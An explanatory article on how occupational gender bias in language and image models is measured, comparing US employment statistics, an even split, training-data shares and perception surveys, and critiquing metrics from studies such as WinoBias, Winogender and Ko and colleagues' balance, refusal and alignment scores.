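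In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found this kind of cancellation with FitBERT, a model that fills in blanks in sentences. FitBERT showed no overall amplification relative to US labour figures, although it generally leaned towards "he". They warn that it would be simplistic to conclude from this that the model raises no concerns about gender and occupation.

### What correlation hides

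Correlation with employment shares is popular because it reduces many occupations to one number. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) use it for Winogender sentences in which the pronoun refers to the worker. They blank out the pronoun and measure how likely a model is to choose a female, male or neutral one. They then correlate the probability of a female pronoun with the BLS figure for women's share of each occupation.

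They write that a correlation of 1 implies that a model perfectly reflects employment statistics. That isn't so, because points can fit a straight line perfectly when the line has the wrong slope, as in the earlier example of three occupations, or the wrong height. With both shares written as fractions, take a model that follows:

m = 0.45 + 0.1s

This model's correlation with the employment share is exactly 1, but even if s ran from 0 to 1, m would only run from 0.45 to 0.55. In its outputs, 45.2% of carpenters and 54.5% of secretaries are women, so a reader who saw them would probably call the model even-handed. In the table above, its mean parity gap is 2.5 points and its mean statistical gap is 22.9 points.

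A model's female shares can also correlate highly with employment shares while leaving out a large number of women. If they were 20 points below the employment share in every occupation that is at least 20% women, the correlation would stay high. In the actual data that Rudinger and colleagues used, the female shares in text rise with the employment shares but are systematically lower.

Ganguli and colleagues have better evidence for one result. They put the BLS percentage for each occupation into the prompt, asked their largest model to match it, and also plotted the model's probabilities against the percentages. The two were roughly equal, which the correlation alone could not have shown.

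*Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2024) uses the slope of the line instead. This would reveal the error in the model above, whose slope is 0.1, while a perfect match in m has a slope of 1. (The paper's own scale is twice as long, so its perfect slope is 2.) But the slope doesn't measure the height of the line. A model that was ten points too low everywhere would have a perfect slope and a perfect correlation, and only the statistical gap would show the error.

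A correlation of zero is even harder to interpret. Ganguli and colleagues point out that it can arise because a model mostly uses neutral pronouns, or because it gives male and female pronouns equal probability on average. When they asked their largest model to avoid stereotypes and reason about how to do so, it mostly chose neutral pronouns, and when it did choose a gendered one, it chose roughly at random.

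A model can also have a correlation near zero while being far from parity. It could write "he" about 90% of the time for every occupation, with small variations unrelated to s, which would give a parity gap of about 40 points. Or it could assign each occupation a gender by coin flip and always use that gender, so that, for example, all carpenters were women and all nurses were men. The parity gap would then be exactly 50 points. If a model's female share m is identical in every occupation, the correlation is undefined because it requires m to vary.

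For these reasons, a paper that reports a correlation should also give at least the average female share, one of the gaps, and the percentage of neutral outputs.

### Base rates in an ambiguous sentence

So far, s has been a target for the percentage of women in an occupation. In a coreference test, the model has to choose between two people, and the relevant probability is a different one. Take this sentence:

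> The physician told the secretary that she had missed a call.

"She" could be either of them. In the WinoBias figures, women are 38% of physicians and 95% of secretaries. Suppose that the two are equally likely to have missed a call, and that the physicians and secretaries in such sentences have the same gender mix as US workers. Now imagine 100 cases in which the physician missed the call and 100 in which the secretary did. The pronoun is "she" in 38 of the physician's cases and 95 of the secretary's, so:

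P(secretary | she) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.38) ≈ 0.71

This calculation uses Bayes' rule with equal starting odds. The employment shares serve as base rates, meaning how common women or men are in each job before one looks at the case at hand. The answer is 71% rather than 95% because 95% is the probability that a secretary is a woman, and the question is how likely this woman is to be the secretary. For "he", the same calculation gives a probability of 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.05), or about 93%, that the man is the physician.

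The result depends on assuming equal starting odds. If the secretary is twice as likely to have missed the call because secretaries answer most calls, the probability that "she" is the secretary rises from 71% to 83%. Employment figures don't measure who misses calls.

Benchmarks usually use "she" and "he" equally often, which complicates the comparison further. Suppose a model reads 100 "she" sentences and 100 "he" sentences about this pair and picks each worker exactly as often as the base rates imply. It will choose the physician about 29 times for "she" and 93 times for "he", so women make up only 24% of its physicians even though it used the 38% correctly. The share falls because "she" occurred 133 times and "he" only 67 times in the imagined 200 cases, while the benchmark uses each 100 times. A researcher who subtracted 24 from 38 would report a statistical gap of 14 points even though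 the model followed the base rates.

Ko and colleagues use ambiguous WinoBias sentences and score each occupation by how often the model picks it for "she" minus how often it picks it for "he". They expect a perfectly aligned model to score 2s − 1, where s is the fraction of workers in the occupation who are women. This gives −0.24 for physicians. Bayes' rule gives the same score if the women's shares of the two occupations in a sentence add up to 100%. For the physician and the secretary they add up to 133%, so the physician's score should be −0.64. A model that uses base rates correctly may still have an overall slope near 2, because the slope combines many pairs, but its scores for individual occupations needn't lie on the line.

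### When the sentence settles the answer

Base rates matter less as the sentence provides more information. Compare:

> The physician prescribed the secretary a drug that she had often prescribed before.

Physicians, unlike secretaries, prescribe drugs. If this favours the physician by 1,000 to 1, and the base rates favour the secretary by only 95 to 38, or 2.5 to 1, the combined odds are 400 to 1 for the physician. A reader who takes full account of employment statistics should therefore give the same answer as one who has never seen them.

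A model that picks the secretary here has either given the statistics far too much weight or misread the sentence. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* likewise argues that language models should prioritize factual accuracy over reproducing real-world statistical biases.

That paper also found more bias in occupations with very unequal workforces than in more balanced ones, as one would expect of a model that uses gender as evidence. The sentence has to outweigh odds of only 2.5 to 1 for the physician and the secretary, compared with 45 to 1 for the carpenter and the receptionist in the earlier example. A model that is moderately weak at reading would make errors with the carpenter and the receptionist, but perhaps none with the physician and the secretary.

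### Always choosing the likelier option

A probability of 71% doesn't tell a model what to answer. It could pick the secretary in 71% of ambiguous "she" sentences, or in all of them. If the aim is to be right as often as possible, it should pick the secretary every time:

always choose the secretary: right 71% of the time

choose in proportion: right 0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 59% of the time

The model therefore chooses an answer with a 71% probability 100% of the time. For "he", the same policy always selects the physician, so the model's physicians are all men, although 38% of real physicians are women. The model's estimates are correct, but it excludes female physicians when it turns those estimates into answers. Rudinger and colleagues proposed the same mechanism to explain the missing female managers.

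The policy also concentrates the errors on one group, as in the carpenter example. If a weak hint favours the physician by 2 to 1, the base rates outweigh it when the pronoun is "she" and reinforce it when the pronoun is "he". The model therefore gets every such sentence wrong when the physician is female and right when the physician is male. The policy maximises total accuracy given the information the model has extracted, but it fails accuracy parity completely for physicians.

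Free text has the same problem. Suppose a chatbot gives "he" a probability of 62% when it continues a story about a physician, and 38% of real physicians are women. If the chatbot samples from its probabilities, 38% of its physicians will be women, and if it always picks the most likely word, none will be. Its statistical gap is either 0 or 38 points, depending on how it is set to pick words. When Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, they used the probabilities instead of the chosen words, because the whole distribution is needed when a blank has no right answer.

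Training can also push a model to one extreme. Jiang and colleagues tried to teach four models an even gender split with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Afterwards, the mean error was 0.500 for all four models, the largest value possible. This means that for practically every occupation, nearly all the outputs had the same gender.

### The training text as a reference point

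A model might get its imbalance from the data it learned from or add to it. To find out, one can replace the employment share with the female share in the training data. A year before they published WinoBias, the same five researchers did this for systems that describe images. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, define the bias of an output o, such as the activity "cooking", towards a gender g as:

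b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of times o and g occur together, and the sum runs over all genders g′. With two genders, b(cooking, woman) is the fraction of people cooking who are women. Bias amplification is the increase in b from the training data to the model's predictions on new images, for the gender with more than half of the cases in the training data. The amplification formula earlier in this section is the same, except that it measures the increase from the employment share.

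Women were about 66% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the model's predictions. For "tuning" (an instrument or an engine, for example), the share of men rose from 87.8% to 100%. Bias increased by an average of 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and by 3.6 points across 66 kinds of object in a different dataset. According to the paper, a simple classifier trained only for accuracy on unbalanced data learns to predict the majority label every time, which is the policy from the physician example.

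The choice between employment shares and training data can reverse the verdict. Women are 9.2% of doctors in Winogender's text data and 38% in WinoBias's employment data. If a model makes 20% of doctors women, it amplifies the workforce's imbalance by 18 points but reduces the text's by about 11. A developer could truthfully report that training reduced the bias in the data, while a critic could point out that the model exaggerates the male majority among doctors.

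The training data can serve as a reference point without any view about parity. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that a model that treats women and men differently has no amplification if its rates equal those in the training data. The measure is also compatible with perfect accuracy. If 66% of the people cooking in a set of images are women, a model that labels every image correctly has zero amplification but can't satisfy parity. The drawback is that a model passes even if it exactly reproduces a heavily biased dataset.

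Wang and Russakovsky found several faults in the 2017 measure, including its use of 50% as the dividing line. In one of the two datasets, men were 56% of the people shown with ovens, so the measure classed ovens as male. But the dataset contained about 2.5 times as many men as women, so ovens appeared with women more often than expected. The model strengthened this link between women and ovens, and the measure counted the change as a reduction in bias. Wang and Russakovsky instead test whether a gender and an object occur together more often than they would by chance.

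A model that predicts one gender too often overall can also appear to amplify bias. In one test, the model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images, when the correct figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off so that the model predicted men at the correct overall rate, measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Almost all the measured amplification in this case came from a general preference for "man".

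Their third objection is that the measure doesn't separate using a person's gender to predict the object from using the object to predict the gender. These differ in the same way as the fraction of women who are nurses and the fraction of nurses who are women. Men's share of the people shown with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions because the model too often labelled people beside keyboards as men, even though it predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men.

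Balanced data also causes problems, because a measure of amplification needs a direction. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) note in *DPA* that some count-based measures fail on balanced datasets, while others don't register negative amplification. To get around this when they measured FitBERT against an even split, Wang and Russakovsky moved the reference point from 0.5 by one ten-millionth, towards "he" or "she" according to the occupation's label in WinoBias. So even their comparison with parity relied on US employment figures to decide which direction counted as biased.

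Finally, the training data has to be comparable with the test. Wang and Russakovsky estimated text shares for FitBERT by counting how often occupations and gendered words occur together in Wikipedia. They acknowledge that this would count "She went to see the doctor" as evidence of a female doctor. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the images that Stable Diffusion produces for occupations with its training images, and at first found considerable amplification. But the training captions often included a person's gender, while the test prompts didn't. Once they accounted for such differences, amplification fell drastically. A text share for "doctor" is also a fair reference point only if it comes from sentences like those in the test.

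## Experiments that score models against both reference points

Several groups of researchers have compared real models with both labour statistics and an even split. The two comparisons often lead to opposite verdicts, as expected from the arithmetic, but some models do badly on both.

### The share of nurses who are women and the share of women who are nurses

In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) tested the small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In 2021 it was the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The method is still relevant, though the results are dated because the model, with 124 million parameters, is tiny by later standards.

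The researchers collected 396,000 completions of prompts such as "The woman works as a ...". Many of the prompts also indicated the person's ethnicity, religion, sexuality, politics or origin. They took the 50 jobs that GPT-2 named most often and matched 44 of them to categories in the 2019 Current Population Survey.

These prompts state a gender and the model supplies the job. To find women's share of each job, Kirk and colleagues had to turn the result round and weight it by the real size of each group. Leaving ethnicity aside, the calculation amounts to:

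women's share of a job = W·p / (W·p + M·q)

Here p and q are the percentages of women's and men's completions that name the job, and W and M are women's and men's shares of US employment. Because W and M come from official figures, this method can't detect a model that writes about too many women or too many men overall.

GPT-2 ranked jobs by their share of women in much the same order as the US workforce. Kirk and colleagues measured a Kendall's tau of 0.628 between the two rankings. Tau is the fraction of job pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders, so about 81% of pairs were in the same order. In jobs where women are under 25% of US workers, the share of women GPT-2 predicted was on average 8.7 percentage points above the workforce share. In jobs where they are over 75%, it was 6.5 points below. GPT-2 was therefore mostly between the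 workforce share and an even split, where a prediction is too high by one reference point and too low by the other. There were exceptions, such as bus drivers, for whom it predicted too few women by both.

The same completions look much worse when judged by which jobs GPT-2 gave to women. The five most frequent (waitress, nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher) made up 41% of completions for women, while the five most common jobs among American women employ 17% of them. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%. GPT-2 gave the job of nurse to 11% of women, compared with about 4% in reality.

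Both findings can hold because women's share of a job depends only on the ratio of p to q. If a model assigned nursing to both women and men at three times the real rates, women's share of its nurses would still be right, but far too many of its women would be nurses.

Some of the concentration may come from the job titles. Kirk and colleagues point out that "waitress" is already a female word. Official statistics also split workers into 567 categories, many narrower than the titles people use in ordinary sentences. Narrow categories would make the real top five's share look small for both genders, though, and the excess was larger for women (2.4 times the real share) than for men (1.7 times).

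### A descriptive score that one constant answer can earn

In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) give each model two scores, one for each reference point. They write short sentences in which a gendered word such as "she", "the uncle" or "the sisters" comes before a verb phrase and an occupation. They hide the gendered word and record the probability the model assigns to each word that could fill the gap. Averaging over 28 gendered words and six verb phrases gives a female and a male percentage for every occupation.

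The next step uses the percentages to label each occupation as female if it is more than 55% female, male if it is more than 55% male, and balanced otherwise. The descriptive score is the percentage of occupations for which the model's label matches the label from official statistics. The normative score is the percentage of occupations that the model labels balanced. Higher is better on both, although the paper calls them bias scores.

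An occupation that is female or male in the official figures can add to one score or the other, but never to both. If B is the percentage of occupations that are balanced in those figures, then:

normative score + descriptive score ≤ 100 + B

These are the results for the English models, with the descriptive score split by the type of occupation it came from:

| Model and country | Normative | Descriptive | From female jobs | From male jobs | From balanced jobs |
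|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, UK | 18.05 | 35.33 | 33.02 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| BERT large, UK | 13.73 | 40.43 | 31.63 | 7.56 | 1.23 |
| RoBERTa base, UK | 0.15 | 34.56 | 34.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa large, UK | 0.00 | 34.56 | 34.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BERT base, US | 17.25 | 43.29 | 39.93 | 0.95 | 2.39 |
| BERT large, US | 12.46 | 48.88 | 40.09 | 7.02 | 1.75 |
| RoBERTa base, US | 0.15 | 42.81 | 42.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
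| RoBERTa large, US | 0.31 | 42.81 | 42.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) are fill-in-the-blank models. RoBERTa's score of 42.81 for the United States overstates its knowledge of the workforce, because every point comes from occupations that are mostly female. It got no mostly male or balanced occupations right, and it treated almost none as balanced. It probably labelled nearly every occupation female. A program that always answered "female" would score exactly the percentage of occupations on the list that are mostly female, which would explain why both sizes of RoBERTa have the same score to two decimal places.

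This also explains why RoBERTa seems to reflect the American workforce better than the British one. A constant answer scores 8 points more on the US list because a larger share of that list is female.

BERT's results are also weak compared with this constant answer. The large version beats it by about 6 points in each country and the base version by less than 1. The two French models show the opposite pattern to RoBERTa, since their descriptive scores of 34.10 and 37.08 come entirely from male occupations. Touileb and colleagues call most of the descriptive scores adequate, which is too generous. If they had averaged the accuracy for female, male and balanced occupations, RoBERTa would have scored at most 33% (the average of 100%, 0% and 0%), the same as any constant answer.

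The inequality also shows that any of these models could have improved on both scores at once, so the conflict between the two reference points didn't limit their results. The best total in the table is BERT large's 61 for the United States, when at least 100 was possible.

### Balance, refusal and alignment

Ko and colleagues give models WinoBias sentences, ask them to choose one of the two workers or "Unknown", and compute three scores from the answers. For each of the 40 occupations, they first calculate the difference described earlier, which is how much more often a model picks that worker for "she" than for "he". The balance score is the average absolute difference, where 0 is perfectly balanced and 1 is the worst possible. The refusal score is the fraction of "Unknown" answers, and its ideal value is 1. The alignment score is the slope of the line relating the differences to women's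 employment shares, and its target is 2.

The table gives the open models' scores before and after tuning with human feedback. The GPT models were available only in tuned form.

| Model | Balance (target 0) | Refusal (target 1) | Alignment (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.090 → 0.070 | 0.286 → 0.489 | 0.092 → 0.091 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.092 → 0.269 | 0.160 → 0.059 | 0.185 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.082 → 0.285 | 0.035 → 0.119 | 0.161 → 0.992 |
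| Mistral 7B | 0.080 → 0.083 | 0.338 → 0.306 | 0.027 → 0.058 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.079 → 0.242 | 0.157 → 0.170 | −0.005 → −0.859 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.331 | 0.003 | 1.184 |
| GPT-4 | 0.422 | 0.001 | 1.537 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.574 | 0.001 | 2.098 |

Of the 17 models in the study, GPT-4o mini is the closest to the alignment target and the furthest from balance. Llama 2 7B Chat, the tuned version of Llama 2 7B, scores best on both balance and refusal but has almost no alignment. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current products, but the ranking clearly reverses when the reference point changes.

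The effect of tuning varied between models. It made Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B rely much more on gender, in the direction of US statistics, and left Mistral almost unchanged. Qwen2 also began to rely on gender, but in the opposite direction, tending to match "she" with mostly male occupations. Ko and colleagues suspect that Qwen2's developers overcorrected for bias, but they could not check this without details of the training data.

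Qwen2's results are the strongest reason to report more than one score. After tuning, its balance score of 0.242 is close to Llama 2 13B's 0.269, but one model follows the stereotype and the other reverses it, a difference that only the alignment score shows.

A low balance score isn't always a sign of fairness, because a model that picks options at random or always answers "Unknown" also scores about 0. Most of the untuned models have balance scores below 0.1 and alignment near zero, as one would expect if they mostly failed to do the task. Refusals explain only part of Llama 2 7B Chat's low balance score of 0.070. If it had refused about half the time and otherwise behaved like GPT-4o mini, it would have scored about 0.29.

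#### How much of the trade-off is built in

Ko and colleagues observe that models with better alignment tend to have worse balance, and they acknowledge that this follows from the definitions. They expect a perfectly aligned model to score 2s − 1 for each occupation. In their employment figures, the average absolute value of 2s − 1 over the 40 occupations is 0.46, so a model exactly on the line for perfect alignment cannot have a balance below 0.46.

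For five models, the alignment and balance scores give almost the same information. The alignment score is between 3.4 and 3.7 times the balance score for all three GPT models and for the tuned versions of Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. These models differ mainly in how strongly they respond to gender, and both scores roughly measure that strength.

#### Is 2 the right slope?

The base-rate calculation for the physician and the secretary gives a way to check the target. Let a and b be the two occupations in a sentence, and let S be the sum of their female shares. If both workers are equally plausible and a model picks each one as often as the base rates imply, Bayes' rule gives:

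score of a = (s_a − s_b) / (S × (2 − S))

When S is 1, this equals 2s_a − 1, as Ko and colleagues assume. For other pairs, the difference is larger than s_a − s_b, because S × (2 − S) is less than 1. The table below applies this formula to their employment figures, pairing every mostly male occupation with every mostly female one.

| Invented model | Balance | Refusal | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
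| Always "Unknown" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin flip between the two workers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 2s − 1 for every occupation | 0.46 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Base rates, picking in proportion | 0.48 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Base rates, always picking the likelier worker | 1 | 0 | 3.2 |

A model that uses base rates perfectly would have a slope of 1.8 or 3.2, depending on how it turns probabilities into answers. Ko and colleagues recorded only the option that each model rated highest, so 3.2 is the relevant figure for a model that relies on base rates alone. A slope near 2 doesn't show that a model uses base rates. If gender alone decided the answer in 65% of sentences and played no part in the rest, the slope would be about 2.1, almost the same as GPT-4o mini's, even though the model would not use any differences in employment share within the mostly male or the mostly female group. Its balance score would be 0.65,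 somewhat worse than GPT-4o mini's 0.574.

Ko and colleagues treat the sentences as having no right answer because grammar doesn't settle who the pronoun refers to. But in one of their examples, a labourer eats more than a receptionist "as he is hungry", and most readers would conclude that the labourer is hungry. A model that gave the sensible answer to every sentence of this kind, whatever the pronoun, would have an alignment of 0. To get closer to 2, it would sometimes have to follow the pronoun's gender over the sentence's meaning.

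### Telling a model which standard to follow

Ganguli and colleagues tried to move models between the two reference points using only instructions. With no instruction, the correlation between a model's probability of a female pronoun and women's employment share was about 0.6 at every size they tested, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. An instruction to avoid gender stereotyping lowered the correlation only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. It came close to 0 only when the largest model was also told to write out how it would avoid bias before it answered. When told to match the statistics, the largest model had a correlation close to 1.

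Avoiding stereotypes is the more impressive of these two successes, because the instruction didn't define bias and the model had to interpret it. The instruction to match the labour statistics supplied the percentage for each occupation, such as a 90% chance of female pronouns for a nurse. The correlation near 1 therefore shows that the model could follow a number, and it would presumably have followed a false number just as well. To test whether a model has learned the US workforce statistics, one would have to ask it to match them without supplying them.

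Ganguli and colleagues present the result as evidence that people can steer large models towards either standard, and take no position on which is better. That claim only requires the models to follow instructions. More training with human feedback had no clear effect on the correlation, but it tended to make the model put all its probability on one gender. This is a problem for anyone who wants outputs to match a percentage, since a model that puts all its probability on "she" for every nurse can't produce one male nurse in ten.

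Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, tested the instruction to avoid bias on Mistral 7B. They turned Winogender into multiple-choice questions with "she", "he" and "they" as options and scored how often the model chose the unbiased pronoun. The instruction improved the score in the first round, but repeating it in later rounds did not raise the score further. So a model with 7 billion parameters could benefit from such an instruction, although Ganguli and colleagues had seen this only in models with at least 22 billion.

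Liu and colleagues also compared the model's internal states with those produced by ten openly biased sentences, and found that the instruction made the two only slightly less similar. They hypothesise that the model takes a shortcut to an acceptable answer and keeps the underlying association. The evidence is indirect, because it measures bias by similarity to ten sentences. If the hypothesis is right, a model could meet either reference point under instruction and return to its old behaviour when the instruction is missing.

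Gorti, Chadha and Gaur (2024), in *Unboxing Occupational Bias*, compare the outputs of seven language models with the distributions in official US labour data. They then add examples from that data to reduce what they call bias, and report substantially lower bias scores. If the score measures distance from the labour data, the improvement is much like the high correlation in Ganguli and colleagues' experiment, because in both cases the model was given the figures it was then tested against.

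Whether the method makes a model fairer depends on where the model starts. If the invented model with three occupations matched the labour data perfectly, its results for CEOs would improve by either reference point, but someone who wants an even split would call the changes for carpenters and nurses new bias.

### The same comparison with images

*VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes et al., 2023) extended Winogender to models that handle images and text. Its 690 images show people in 23 occupations, alone or with a second person such as a patient or client. Human annotators labelled how masculine or feminine each person looked. In the first task, a model receives a picture of a doctor, for example, and chooses between "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient".

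Because the image determines the correct answer, Hall and colleagues use accuracy parity as the standard. They also test whether each occupation's accuracy gap correlates with US employment shares. They find no pattern for CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image. For BLIP-2, which writes captions, the gap does correlate with the US figures. The model recognises men more reliably in occupations with few women, such as engineering, and women more reliably in occupations with many.

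CLIP still failed accuracy parity. It was 14 points more accurate for women than for men when the picture showed one person and 27 points more accurate when there were two. Checking only for a correlation with labour statistics would not have revealed this gap. When the two people had different genders, CLIP chose the right pronoun only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Part of its problem was therefore matching each person to the right job.

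In the second task, which has no right answer, a model gets a neutral caption such as "the doctor and their patient" and ranks images of doctors, half of whom look masculine and half feminine. The standard is equal representation among the top results. CLIP recognised women more accurately, but it tended to rank men higher and so showed women less often. The strength of this tendency varied widely between occupations. Equal representation is easy to justify as the standard in this task because the images were evenly split. It would be harder to justify for a search engine whose image collection was 90% male.

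### Do newer models produce too many women?

Several recent studies compare the genders of model-generated characters with US labour statistics. Two of them find that the models overrepresent women in most occupations.

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the openings of stories about characters in 106 occupations. They collected 75 openings per occupation from each model and inferred each character's gender from the name. They checked 3,000 of these by hand and found that the inferred gender was correct in 98.8% of them.

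Women typically made up 65% to more than 80% of a model's characters. Averaged over the occupations, the share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below US employment figures, depending on the model. The overall results are no better when measured against an even split. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations and men in only 5. Some jobs that are close to even or slightly male in reality, such as lawyer, had mostly female characters.

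Yet the models' rankings of occupations still resembled the ranking from US employment figures, with a Kendall's tau between 0.34 and 0.66. For all ten models, the correlation was higher with a ranking from an older survey of how male or female people believe each job to be, at between 0.46 and 0.74. Chen, Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models follow perceptions more closely than employment. That may be right, but ties in the official figures could account for some of the difference. Those figures often put several jobs into one category, so "writer" and "author", for example, have the same employment share, while the survey rates them separately.

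Like the correlations discussed earlier, Kendall's tau doesn't detect an excess of women that is the same in every occupation. But someone who saw only the average could conclude that the models had dropped the old stereotype, when they had kept the order of the occupations and moved most of them towards women.

#### When the shift appears in training

Chen, Zhan and colleagues suspect that the excess comes from the training that developers use to make models helpful and inoffensive. As evidence, they cite GPT-2 XL, which had no such training and generated main characters who were 82% men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

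*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* has a better design for this question because it follows one model, OLMo 3 7B, through its training. The researchers asked each version for a story about a person with a given occupation and level of education but no stated gender, and another model classified the gender in the result. They then estimated how each later stage changed the odds of a female character, compared with the model before any of this extra training:

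| Training stage | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Training on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

The effect of an odds ratio of 3.14 depends on the share of an occupation's characters who were women at first. A share of 10% rises to 26%, 50% rises to 76%, and 90% rises to 97%. The same training can therefore move one occupation closer to an even split by reducing its male majority, and move another further away by creating or enlarging a female majority.

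By the end, the model gave women a larger share of each occupation than they held in the 2025 US workforce, except in the most male-dominated ones. Its carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly male. The researchers describe the US figures as a reference point, not a target, so they don't treat every difference from them as an error.

The evidence that training caused the shift is weaker than the steady rise suggests. The original model can't follow instructions, so the researchers had it continue a first-person description, while they asked the later versions directly for a story. This change of prompt may account for part of the first jump. The later versions shared a prompt, but their confidence intervals overlap so much that the order of the three stages could be due to chance. The original model already gave women a larger share than the US figures do in nearly all of the 84 occupations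 from which the researchers chose their final 15.

The cause isn't obvious from the training examples either. In the first-stage training text, female words were only 7.7% more frequent than male ones, and the passages that mentioned the chosen occupations were mostly about men. The researchers conclude that neither fact explains the rise. The shares of male and female mentions in a training text may therefore not reliably predict what a model will produce, at least when that text is only one part of its training.

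#### A study that finds exaggeration instead

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, reached a different result. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, and collected more than 1.5 million. Each profile was a form with seven fields, one of which was gender.

Their analysis separates two errors that a single average or correlation would mix up. The first is producing too many or too few women in an occupation with a typical female share. The second is making female shares differ more or less between occupations than they do in the workforce. The stories from Chen, Zhan and colleagues' models had a large error of the first kind.

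All four models in this newer study exaggerated the differences between occupations. They tended to give nearly all the workers in an occupation the same gender, so their output resembled that of the invented model that uses only the majority gender. This amplification is a fault by either reference point. Van der Linden and colleagues found it in models from the United States, China and France, which suggests that it doesn't come from one company's choices.

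The two results come from different models and different tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. A story needs a particular character with a name, and a writer, human or machine, may choose an unusual one to make the story interesting. A form with a gender field is closer to a request for the typical case. Van der Linden and colleagues used one fixed prompt and warn that their findings apply only to that prompt. Running both prompts on the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task. Until someone does that, any claim that language models now over-represent or under-represent women needs to name the models and the prompt.

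## Surveys of what people believe and prefer

Employment shares and an even split don't measure what people think, so surveys can provide a third reference point. Most of these surveys ask people how female or male they believe an occupation to be, which gives its perceived share of women or men. Ko and colleagues instead asked people which of a model's possible answers they found least objectionable.

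### How researchers measure perceived shares

Psychologists who study reading need words that readers associate with one gender, so they ask people to rate long lists of nouns. They call the average ratings "norms". Several AI studies use the norms in Kennison and Trofe's *Comprehending Pronouns* (2003). Eighty English speakers estimated how likely each of 405 nouns was to refer to a woman, a man or both. One version of the scale ran from 1 (mostly female) to 7 (mostly male), and another reversed it. Kennison and Trofe stressed in the instructions that participants should give their own opinions.

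To compare these ratings with employment shares, researchers have to convert them into percentages. Chen, Zhan and colleagues use this formula:

male percentage = (rating − 1) / 6 × 100

The formula converts a rating of 4 to 50% and a rating of 7 to 100%, but 7 was labelled "mostly male". A participant who thought that 85% of plumbers were men could reasonably choose 7, and their answer would be converted to 100%, as if they thought all plumbers were men.

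In *Norms on the gender perception of role nouns*, Misersky, Gygax and colleagues (2013) asked 1,408 students to estimate the percentage of women in the groups that role nouns describe. The study covered seven European languages, with up to 422 nouns per language. Participants answered on a scale from 0% to 100% women in steps of ten. The researchers told them to estimate the actual percentage, not the one they thought right. Female and male students gave similar estimates on average.

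Speakers of the seven languages ranked the nouns in much the same way, with a correlation of at least 0.856 between any two languages, but their estimates for some occupations differed widely. English speakers thought that 32% of tailors were women, while Slovak speakers thought that 84% were. A follow-up with the same main title, *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns* (2023), adds estimates from Chinese, Finnish and Russian speakers, collected between 2015 and 2019.

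### How far beliefs depart from employment

Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, compared the English estimates, which came from students at a British university, with real UK figures for 290 of the nouns. The perceived share of women averaged 43% and the real share 44%, and the two correlated at 0.755. The correlation rose to 0.849 when they kept only the 205 nouns that matched an official category well.

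People know roughly which jobs have more women, but they underestimate how unequal the extremes are. Perceived shares of women ran from 15% to 84%, while official shares ran from 0% to 100%. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.17 for the official shares and 0.30 for the perceived ones. These values must be swapped, because 53 of the official shares were exactly 0% or 100%, which alone would push their standard deviation above 0.17. With the values corrected, the perceived share rises by only about 4 points for every 10-point rise in the official share.

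The survey method accounts for some of this compression. Garnham and colleagues suggest that participants may avoid answering 0% or 100% because they know of exceptions or want to look open-minded. Averaging also moves results away from these extremes, because people can only overestimate the share of women in a job that has none. If nine people answer 0% and one answers 50%, the average is 5%.

Some of the official extremes are also doubtful. The UK statistics office withholds numbers that are too small to be reliable, and Garnham and colleagues had to treat these as zero. They list shoemakers as 0% women but calculate that the true share could be as high as 43%. For seven nouns, including tailor, barber and butler, people overestimated the share of men by more than 50 percentage points, and the researchers trusted the official figure only for barber.

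The next table compares the British students' estimates with the 2023 US employment shares that Ko and colleagues calculated for ten of the WinoBias occupations. Small gaps mean little because the figures come from different countries and years.

| Occupation | US employment share (% women) | Perceived share (% women) |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 92 | 75 |
| Receptionist | 89 | 75 |
| Nurse | 88 | 74 |
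| Tailor | 81 | 32 |
| Writer | 54 | 50 |
| Salesperson | 48 | 49 |
| Physician | 46 | 37 |
| Manager | 42 | 41 |
| Supervisor | 39 | 45 |
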